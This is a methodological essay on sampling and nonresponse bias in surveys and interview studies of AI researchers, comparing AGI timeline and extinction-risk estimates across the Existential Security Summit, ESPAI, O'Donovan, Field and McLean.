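Most summit attendees had presumably spent years thinking about extinction and when AGI might arrive, so a few memos probably did not change their answers on those topics much. Their answers about resources were easier to influence, because whether a problem needs more money depends on who is already working on it, and even an expert can learn that from a memo. The Harvard audience's priorities also shifted. Almost everyone agreed from the start that extinction risk should be a global priority, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

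Jan was probably right that the result on human takeover was the most exposed, but the reading list is unlikely to have created the majority. Without the memos, support would have fallen below half only if they had persuaded at least 14 of the 43 supporters. At Harvard, 22% of well-read people raised their risk estimates. If the memos had won over the same share of all 59 respondents, that would be 13 people, and 30 would still have been in favour without them. The true number was probably lower, since some people answered before they had read anything. The organizers could check by comparing answers from before and after the memos became available.

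The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI is hard to interpret for a different reason, which Jan also pointed out. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more work on human takeover means less work on something else. Misaligned AI is an obvious place to cut because it already gets so much attention. An average of −0.14 could therefore come from people who consider misaligned AI the greatest danger.

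### AGI dates at the summit and in ESPAI

The attendees largely agreed about when AGI will arrive. Half of the dates they gave for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. Even that is earlier than the main forecast from the 2023 round of ESPAI, the survey of authors at leading AI conferences. That survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation.

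| | Summit | ESPAI, tasks | ESPAI, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | February 2026 | autumn 2023 | autumn 2023 |
| Number of answers | 59 | 1,714 | 774 |
| What machines must be able to do | more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy | every task | every occupation |
| Year with an even chance | 2033 | 2047 | 2116 |

A commenter on the summit survey thought the surveys' results differed mostly because their respondents were different people. A partial check using the published figures suggests that the definition and the date affect the central forecast at least as much as who was surveyed.

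Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from the same conferences in the same season and got forecasts 69 years apart depending on whether they asked about tasks or occupations. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, and they do not know why the forecasts differ so much. The summit's date is only 14 years from the ESPAI date for tasks. The summit's definition is also easier to meet than either of ESPAI's because it requires only 90% of jobs, so respondents did not have to guess when the last and most difficult occupation would become automatable.

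The question format explains some of the 14-year gap. Half of the ESPAI respondents gave a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For tasks, respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The summit organizers used the first format, so the fairer comparison is with 2040, 17 years after 2023, which halves the gap to seven years.

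The difference in survey dates could easily explain the remaining seven years. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a further shift of about half that size would close the gap even if the summit's guests were no different from conference authors.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals, supports this reading. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, almost the same date that the summit's guests gave, even though the two groups work in different fields. However, the two surveys may have defined AGI differently.

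Their views on risk look further apart. Only 40% of the national security professionals saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people or more. At the summit, everyone who answered saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a far worse outcome. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if the summit's organizers had selected attendees much more for concern about risk than for expecting AGI early.

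Selection probably did more to narrow the spread of dates than to bring the typical date forward. In the comments, titotal argued that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. If so, people with late dates were missing from the summit because they had chosen other careers. The passage of time is a weaker explanation for the narrow spread, because individual ESPAI forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 but did not converge. The easier definition probably also narrowed the spread, since forecasters can differ by many decades about the last few occupations.

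One commenter overstated the contrast by comparing the summit's five-year range with an ESPAI range from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That range comes from a chart that appears to combine the questions about tasks and occupations. If so, it reflects the 69-year difference between the answers to the two questions as well as disagreement among respondents.

The same commenter also cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Another reader pointed out that this range describes one person's uncertainty, while the summit's range describes how much 59 people's central estimates differ. Even if all 59 had answered 2033, each could have been very unsure.

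### Other events

In 2006, the organizers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference attended by many prominent AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Six years later, the median respondent among the AGI conference attendees Müller and Bostrom polled gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040. The questions were different and AI had advanced, but a conference devoted to building AGI will also attract people who think it is possible.

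Event attendees can also skew a survey's combined result. Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The average was 24% among attendees of the AGI conferences, 18% at the philosophy conference, 8% among highly cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The published average across all respondents was 18%. The AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responses, because they had the highest response rate. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average to about 12%.

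The 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) yielded a very different sample from the summit's. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about their views on studies with human participants. They recruited mainly from a database of conference attendees who had published a paper or held a senior position. They also posted the survey on social media and used Google Scholar to find researchers who had written influential papers, prioritizing disciplines with too few respondents. Anyone who described their own work as relevant to AI safety and ethics could take part.

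Of the 93 respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied how AI affects people and society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory. The social and philosophical groups, which cover AI ethics, made up 39% of the sample. Most respondents (71%) worked or studied at universities, and only seven worked in industry. About 85% of Bo and colleagues' respondents had at least two years of research experience on any AI-related topic. In AE Studio's forum survey, which counted only alignment work, the figure was about 40%.

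Nobody asked these researchers for a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, so their answers cannot confirm or contradict the summit's 25%. They did rate the level of risk in four scenarios, and they put human extinction and biased automated decisions above the loss of programming skills and the decline of minority languages. They also thought extinction was much less likely to be under way already. Many of the respondents were ethics researchers, and as a group they did not dismiss extinction, but they ranked it alongside biased automated decisions, which the summit's organizers had no reason to ask about.

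Respondents' disciplines affected their answers on the survey's main subject, which was how much more useful they found studies with human participants than methods without them, such as automated benchmarks. For serious harms that are already happening, Bo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this preference at 0.74 points on a five-point scale for researchers who study AI's social effects and 0.42 for technical researchers. The average for "AI safety and ethics researchers" could therefore be close to either number, depending on which group a conference attracts.

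Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on IASEAI attendees and their own professional networks instead of sampling the field systematically. They also note that 91% of their respondents worked in North America or Europe and that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence. They did not publish how many people they contacted or how many respondents came through each route, so readers cannot calculate a response rate, even for the conference database, or compare the attendees with the respondents who came through social media.

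They argue that they probably missed many researchers who are sceptical of human studies, so the true differences between disciplines are larger than the ones they measured. That is right only if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers. If sceptics in every discipline ignored the survey equally often, it would overstate support for human studies in all of them, and the measured differences might be about right.

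One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues in an interview that the IASEAI conference still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics, because safety groups "have money and presence". The same questionnaire at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, would probably have reached more ethicists and far fewer alignment researchers.

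## Author lists from machine learning conferences

Leading machine learning conferences publish the names of everyone whose paper they accept. A surveyor can collect those names, remove duplicates, look up email addresses, and invite either everyone or a random selection. She then knows how many people she invited and how likely each was to be invited, which she wouldn't know if she posted a link on a forum. But most people on such a list have never worked on AI safety, and many safety researchers are not on it.

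Conference authors and a self-selected audience can give very different estimates of the risk from AI. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 1,321 conference authors estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. When Kestin and Soares adapted the question for people who came to the Harvard lecture on extinction, the median was about 50%. They attribute the gap partly to self-selection, but they had also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of letting people choose any number, and asked more than two years later.

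### Building the list

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 addresses did not work. This left 18,459 people and excluded 15% of the frame before any nonresponse.

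The 2022 round went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The invited group was therefore a probability sample of authors at those two conferences, but the respondents were not, because most of the people invited did not answer.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, started from a much longer list. The team listed all 165,226 people who had written the papers it found in four AI categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them in June 2024. The team calls this a purposive, convenience approach because no ready-made list of AI researchers existed and it had to choose a substitute, but it selected people from that list at random.

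A preprint list includes people in companies and government who never submit to conferences, as well as scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool. It therefore includes people with little connection to AI. In O'Donovan's survey, 32 respondents said that their job did not involve AI at all.

Both kinds of list leave out many people who work on AI safety. In McAleese's 2025 count, about 500 of the 1,100 full-time equivalents are at non-technical organizations, where people write policy reports that seldom appear at machine learning conferences. The lists also omit researchers who post their work only on LessWrong and engineers whose employers keep their work private. New researchers are missing for a while too. For example, someone who published her first conference paper in 2023 was too late for that year's ESPAI.

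Safety researchers who publish at these conferences are on the list, and some of them respond. The 2023 participants who agreed to be named include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that ESPAI still left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics. When Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two venues to six, they compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions wherever they checked. This suggests that adding another technical conference would change little, but it is weak evidence about FAccT because none of the six venues specializes in ethics.

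### Response rates and what they count

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first ESPAI survey, conducted in 2016 with everyone who had published at the two main machine learning conferences the year before as its sampling frame. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated the design with newer authors. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked authors from leading AI venues whether AI systems could have experiences such as pain. The researchers invited 10,550 people by email, and 9,407 of the emails arrived.

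| Survey | Year of the answers | People reached | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, first round (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues) | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, second round | 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI, third round (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 9,407 | 582 | 6% |
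| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 | 7.6% |

ESPAI had a fourth round in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them, so the latest available answers are from 2023 and are now three years old.

Grace and colleagues defend their 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defense of their recruiting, but a typical response rate does not reduce the risk of bias from the 85% who did not respond.

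The response rates in the table count different things. O'Donovan's 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people (5.3%) completed it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them (4.3%). In ESPAI's 2023 round, 95% of respondents finished, or about 14% of the people reached. O'Donovan's survey is larger, and its authors think it is the largest ever of AI researchers, but its 4.3% is less than a third of ESPAI's 14%.

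Published response rates for the 2019 survey differ because they use different denominators. Zhang and colleagues report 524 responses from 2,652 people (20%). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which analyses other questions from the same survey, reports 524 from 3,030 (17%). The larger denominator seems to include people who had answered in 2016 and whom the team invited again. Zhang and colleagues count that group separately, with 352 invitations and 84 responses. The published figures do not show whether the 524 include those 84. If they do, the response rate among new invitees was 17%; otherwise, the rate for everyone was 20%.

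In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the main questions, which asked for forecasts. Some of them may not have answered because a technical error left questions out of some questionnaires. After a few more exclusions, the forecasts came from 296 people, or 11% of the authors contacted. Skipped questions were much less common in ESPAI's 2023 round, where an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding questions about background and those that required written answers.

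Asking in person gets a higher response rate from similar people. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed random attendees at ICML and IJCAI in the summer of 2018, approaching them in person and emailing a link to those who agreed to take part. It collected 286 addresses and received 119 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 42%. (The paper reports 37.5%, but by its own counts that is the rate at a third event where it recruited.) The 42% rate is not directly comparable with the rates in the table, because its denominator excludes anyone who refused on the spot.

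### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

Because an author list names the people who did not respond, a surveyor can look them up. After the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected public information on 406 respondents and on 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents. They described the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small, which is true of only some of them:

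| | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| First degree from Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |

The first three differences are larger than chance would easily produce. Respondents were more often men, had spent less time in the field, and had about 40% fewer citations on average.

Nonresponse bias also requires respondents and nonrespondents to hold different views. The sample was unrepresentative in citations and seniority, but neither predicted when a respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74, but region had little to do with who responded. Moving 4% of the sample from the North American group to the Asian one would bring the average date forward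 by less than two years.

Later checks found a similar pattern. In 2019, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited) and were more likely to work at universities. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents. Compared with the average invitee, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

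In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and co-authors write that most groups responded at similar rates. This understates the 39% shortfall among industry researchers, who build the most capable AI systems. Still, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, so weighting industry properly would not change that result much.

### Did people with different opinions stay away?

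A professor who thinks talk of extinction is foolish may not answer the survey, while a colleague who worries about extinction and has the same job, country and publication record may answer it.

The 2019 survey includes a small direct test of whether respondents differed from nonrespondents, because some of the nonrespondents had already given their opinions in 2016. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered that year and, after exclusions, could match 49 to their earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 had collectively given a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample under the same method. This four-year difference is small next to the spread of individual answers. The test covers only people who had already agreed to one survey, so it cannot show whether those who refuse every time hold different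 views. Zhang and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for extinction risk.

Müller and Bostrom persuaded three of 28 nonrespondents to answer. They gave earlier dates than their groups' means, but a few extremely late answers had made those means decades later. Compared with their groups' medians for a 50% chance of human-level machines, the one reply from the philosophy conference was decades later, while the two from highly cited AI researchers averaged 2025, which was 25 years earlier. These three replies are too few to show a bias in either direction.

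Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in ESPAI in 2023. He told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions because many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some also asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist. If researchers who share his objection also give low estimates of the risk, their absence makes ESPAI's figures too high.

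Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but took part and later regretted it, so the data include at least one critic. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't respond when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that surveys like this therefore draw more junior respondents, which is consistent with the citation figures. Her reason for not responding has little to do with the size of the risk, though. The magazine was also looking for critics, so these three cases cannot show how common each reason is.

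A short calculation gives an idea of what selection by opinion could do. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. Suppose that people with this view were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share among all the people invited would then be

true share = 0.38 / (0.38 + k × 0.62)

If the worried were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the rest (k = 1.5), their true share is 29%. If they were twice as likely, it is 23%, which implies response rates of about 24% among the worried and 12% among the rest. If they were half as likely, it is 55%. Nobody knows k. The worried would be a small minority only if k were well above 2, but the 38% could easily be off by 10 points or more.

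Interest in the subject is one likely cause of such selection. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a long-standing interest did not dominate the sample. The median estimate for extinction was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Even a sample drawn entirely from the first group would therefore have had a median far below the 25% from the summit on existential security. The summit's different question and later date may account for part of the remaining gap.

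### Neutral invitations and payment

To limit selection by opinion, ESPAI mainly relies on withholding the survey's topic until people have decided to take it. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 emails described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention extinction.

A neutral invitation can limit selection bias only among people who don't already know the survey. The 2023 emails named AI Impacts and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of press coverage. Dietterich's complaint began "As in previous years", which suggests he already knew of the survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could look up more about it, and that this becomes more likely with each round. No one has published an experiment that randomly split an author list between neutral and explicit invitations, so the size of the effect is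 unknown.

Müller and Bostrom took almost the opposite approach. In their letter to highly cited researchers, they said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, from which recipients could infer a good deal about his interests. They also asked sceptics to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Of those researchers, 29% responded, compared with 10% of the Greek AI association, whose members received the request through a mailing list. The two groups who had attended the organizers' own conferences responded at much higher rates, which Müller and Bostrom attribute to their knowing who was asking. Mitchell's rule about emails from strangers is consistent with this explanation.

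Payment gives people a reason to respond that does not depend on their views about AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested payment on two random groups of about 1,000 people each, offering one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other nothing. The paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", so within days the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Paying 2,778 respondents could cost up to about $139,000.

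Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the pilot is good evidence that payment raises the response rate. But Grace and colleagues' paper does not give the two rates or compare the two groups' answers. That comparison would have been more useful than the rates for judging bias. If the $50 had brought in people who cared less about the subject, and they had given lower estimates of the risk, the difference would have been a rough guide to the views of those who still did not respond.

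Payment can also bias the sample. The median respondent took 16 minutes, so $50 works out to about $190 an hour, which means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at an AI company. The payment service did not allow some respondents to receive the money, and in some countries the only option was a donation. The low response among industry researchers is consistent with payment appealing mostly to people with lower salaries. It does not prove this, because the same gap might have appeared in the unpaid pilot, and academics were also more likely to respond to the 2019 survey.

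O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, and their response rate was half of ESPAI's. This fits the pilot result, but the two surveys also differed in their sponsors, their questions, how many people they invited, and how recently those people had published, so the gap in response rates cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

### How few of the respondents work on safety

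Even a very large survey of AI researchers includes few safety researchers. Silva's narrow definition counted 3.1% of conference papers as safety research. If the same share of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents in 2023 worked on safety, about 87 of them did. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so about 42 safety researchers would have answered the extinction question quoted above. For a random sample of 42, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 15 percentage points. At the same share, the survey on AI experience by Dreksler and colleagues would have had 18 safety researchers in total.

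These figures are rough because Silva counted papers rather than people. They may be too high for 2023 if safety papers have become more common since then. Grace and colleagues break down their results by region, type of employer and how much respondents had thought about the issues, but do not report safety researchers separately. ESPAI therefore cannot show whether people who publish on safety see more danger than their colleagues at the same conferences.

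A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025), does make that comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people contacted were NeurIPS authors. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, a research program Field was taking part in at the time. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

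Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else, but does not state how many safety researchers there were. There were probably eight, judging from the rounded percentages, which match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. The percentages cannot be shares of all 111 respondents, since 73 academics would be 65.8% and 74 would be 66.7%. Field notes that 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, so 86 is a believable number for those who stated a career.

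One of the eight safety researchers appears to be missing from the comparison. Field asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' averages are 1.86, 4.29, 3.57, 2.57, 1.57, 1.29, 3.71, 2.14 and 4.71. Each is a whole number divided by seven and rounded to two decimals (1.86 is 13/7, for example). Only seven of the hundred possible two-decimal endings can come from sevenths, so nine matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Eight people could not have produced these averages if all of them had answered. The industry averages fit 14 people, the same number as in the career question.

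With seven people, an answer that changes by one point moves the average by 0.14, and a change from one end of the scale to the other moves it by 0.57. The effect on Field's comparisons depends on how far apart the groups were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
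| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

If one safety researcher switched from strong disagreement to strong agreement on the first statement, the group's average would rise to 2.14, still far below the academics' 3.27. On the third statement, a single answer three points lower would reduce the average to 3.29 and reverse the order of the two groups.

The recruitment method is a more serious weakness than the small sample. Fellows in one program have passed the same selection process, and may well have read the same material and discussed it with one another. One would expect people who applied for an AI safety fellowship to agree that the risks are not overstated, so their agreement is little evidence of what a safety researcher at Google DeepMind or a professor who works on robustness thinks.

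Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and suggests that reporting results separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers may partly correct for this. Separate reporting stops an overrepresented group from distorting the overall average, but it cannot correct for selection within a group, which in this survey was strongest among the safety researchers.

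## Interviews and hand-picked expert panels

Interviewers usually choose participants individually, for what they know or where they work. This kind of purposive sampling can show which views exist in a field and why people hold them, but not what share of the field holds each view, because the interviewer's choices affect how often each view appears.

A small group is enough to find most views in a field. If a tenth of the field holds some opinion, a random sample of 17 people has an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) of including at least one person who holds it. A sample of 25 has a 93% chance, and an interviewer who deliberately looks for dissenters can do better. Estimating how common an opinion is takes far more people. A random sample of 17 from a large field has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, and no valid margin can be calculated for 17 hand-picked people.

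### Seventeen interviews on the big picture

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The interviews covered what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what the safety community had got wrong. McLean chose participants for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority and for how easy they were to track down.

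Everyone McLean approached already accepted to some degree that AI posed an existential risk. McLean approached staff at MIRI, but nobody there was available. Their absence is a serious gap even for purposive sampling, which depends on covering the known positions. Several participants criticized MIRI, and McLean acknowledged having little chance to present its side. In describing the sample, McLean mentions no other refusals and no referrals between participants.

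McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and concluded that the field seemed more divided than an outsider might think. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people disagreed, but they can't reliably show how much, because McLean had selected for disagreement.

McLean also cautioned that "N respondents held view X" means that at least N people held the view and thought it worth raising. It does not mean that the others disagreed, since not every topic came up in every interview. For example, four of the 17 participants said a "hard takeoff" was likely, meaning a jump from automated AI research to superintelligence within months or less, and one said it was not. Neither 80% (four of five) nor 24% (four of 17) is much use as an estimate of the share of AI safety experts who expected a hard takeoff.

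Even the yes and no answers required some interpretation. McLean counted seven people as saying roughly that the first human-level AI would be a scaled-up language model with some changes. Two of the seven thought this possibility deserved attention regardless of its likelihood, which is a view about research strategy rather than a forecast.

### Twenty-five interviews on automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that could take over AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each system builds a better successor faster than the last. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

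Of the 182 people invited, 157 (86%) did not take part, and the paper does not separate those who refused from those who never replied. Seven participants came from a literature search, with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through referrals and contacts made at the MATS training program. Field had also relied on fellows of a safety program for a 2025 questionnaire survey.

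All three routes favour people who already take the subject seriously. A researcher who considers the idea of an intelligence explosion silly would appear in the literature search only if she had published a critique of it. Field and colleagues looked for such critiques and say they deliberately tried to include contrarian views.

Of the 25 participants, seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The abstract calls them all "leading researchers", though five were doctoral students.

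### How referral multiplies a circle

In snowball sampling, participants suggest other participants. This is useful when no list of the population exists, and people are more likely to accept an interview if a colleague suggested them. But it carries the make-up of the first group into later rounds, and can exaggerate it.

Suppose an interviewer starts with four people from one circle and one from outside it, and everyone suggests only people from their own side. Each insider's suggestions lead to three more interviews, while each outsider's lead to one. The second round then has 12 insiders and one outsider, and the third has 36 insiders and one outsider. The insiders' share rises from 80% to 92% and then 97%. More generally, if insiders start with a share s and each brings in a new people, while each outsider brings in b, then after k rounds of referral

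share of insiders in the newest round = s × aᵏ / (s × aᵏ + (1 − s) × bᵏ)

If a and b are equal, the share stays at s, so referral neither adds to the original imbalance nor corrects it, however many people the interviewer talks to.

Real participants also suggest people outside their circle, especially when asked to. Field and colleagues asked for names of people who might have thought deeply about the subject, have a different angle or disagree. This is sensible, but participants can only name opponents they have heard of. Asking for people who have "thought deeply" also skews the suggestions towards those who find the subject important.

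The paper doesn't report how many of the ten came by referral and how many through MATS, or how many of them were among the 20 who named automation as a top risk. If all ten were, ten of the 15 people from the other two routes (67%) also named it. If the five who did not name it were all among the ten, everyone from the other two routes (100%) named it. The direction of any bias from referral is therefore unknown.

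The two interview studies also overlap, because David Krueger was one of McLean's 17 participants and supervised Field's study. He had told McLean that the shift from a largely normal world to superhuman AI "running amok" could plausibly take less than a month, with AI improving itself as one possible cause. The overlap doesn't show that he influenced anyone's answers, but it does show that the circle of researchers is small and that the two studies, with 42 participants between them, are not independent.

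### What "20 of 25 researchers" supports

The paper lists only 14 participants who had never worked at a frontier company, so at least six of the 20 were current or former staff. By the same reasoning, at least four of the nine academics were among the 20. Both academics and current or former company staff were therefore seriously concerned about automated AI research in the summer of 2025.

The 20 interviewees who shared the concern were 80% of the 25 interviewed, but that percentage cannot be generalized to AI researchers, or even to the 182 people invited. If none of the other 157 invitees shared the concern, the figure for all 182 would be 11%, and if all of them did, it would be 97%. One of the doctoral students interviewed doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

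Field and colleagues largely chose the mix of employers, which also affects the result. They report that the participants with little concern were largely academics. Suppose the five participants who did not name automation as a top risk were all academics. Then 44% of the academics and 100% of the others named it. If opinions within each group stayed the same but there were four academics for every non-academic, the overall share would be 56%.

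The question also came late in the conversation. Interviewers asked how worried participants were about automated AI research compared with other AI risks only after asking about intelligence explosions and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year. People who have just spent half an hour discussing one danger may rate it higher than they would without that discussion.

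Somebody also has to decide what counts as a "yes" in an open conversation. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. For the categories in the paper's charts, including one on how high a priority the risk was, the team used the AI model Claude to classify the transcripts. The counts vary between the paper's abstract, its main text and Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay for a wider audience:

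| Subject | Abstract | Main text | Field's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research as a top risk | 20 of 25 "identified" it | Most saw serious risks, and many saw it as the main driver of AI risk | 20 of 25 "ranked" it |
| Companies keeping such systems internal | 17 of 25 expected this increasingly | Half of the 20 with a clear view expected it | "Most", and later 50% |
| Openness about AI development | Almost all favoured measures for transparency | Five clearly preferred these to fixed limits | Everyone agreed that visibility was a priority |
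| Whether AI could recursively improve itself | Researchers agreed it was possible | Two clearly dismissed the premise | No disagreement that it was possible |

Some of these differences may have innocent explanations. For example, a person can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed limits, and the figure of 17 includes systems reserved for governments. But the essay's wording is consistently the firmest. Nobody asked the participants to rank a list of risks, and the essay's conclusion omits the two who dismissed recursive self-improvement. The essay does report that 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism about a runaway process, a figure that could support the opposite headline if read alone.

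### From a panel to "the experts"

Field and colleagues say that they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. Such caveats are easily lost when others repeat a result. "20 of the 25 researchers interviewed" can become "20 of 25 researchers", then "80% of researchers", and readers can no longer tell that a small team chose the researchers.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced the results of the Delphi study of 272 experts with "The experts aren't hedging", although the forecast it reported was itself hedged, giving a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Axios also called the 272 "researchers", but MIT Sloan (2026) describes a panel drawn from industry, academia, government and civil society.

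The same announcement says that the experts came from 37 countries, and MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls them "international experts". Drawing experts from many countries makes it more likely that the panel included different views, but it does not make the average representative.

Sceptics of extinction risk can also read too much into a count. Because only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, Responsible AI UK answered the question in its headline with "Our survey suggests not". This is the mistake McLean warned about, because it treats researchers who named a different worry as unconcerned about existential risk.

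### Fifty-three ratings of research priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used a purposive sample to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They divided this research into 105 areas and asked experts to rate each area they knew on two five-point scales, one for its importance in preventing severe harm and one for its tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score.

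The team mostly invited people who had written the papers it cited as examples of each area. It found the others through further literature searches and suggestions from experts. It contacted 470 people in December 2024 and another 45 in February 2025, when some areas had too few responses. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded, which was below the team's goal. The response rate was therefore 10.3%, although the report gives 10.6%, which is the rate for 500 invitations.

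The 10.3% response rate may be too high. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have forwarded the survey to experts outside the list, and because it was anonymous, they cannot trace such referrals. If ten of the 53 respondents had received it that way, the response rate among those invited would be 8.3%.

Many areas received very few ratings because only 53 people were spread over 105 areas. The respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each and an average of 5.2 per area, but these were unevenly spread. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas from the analysis because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability.

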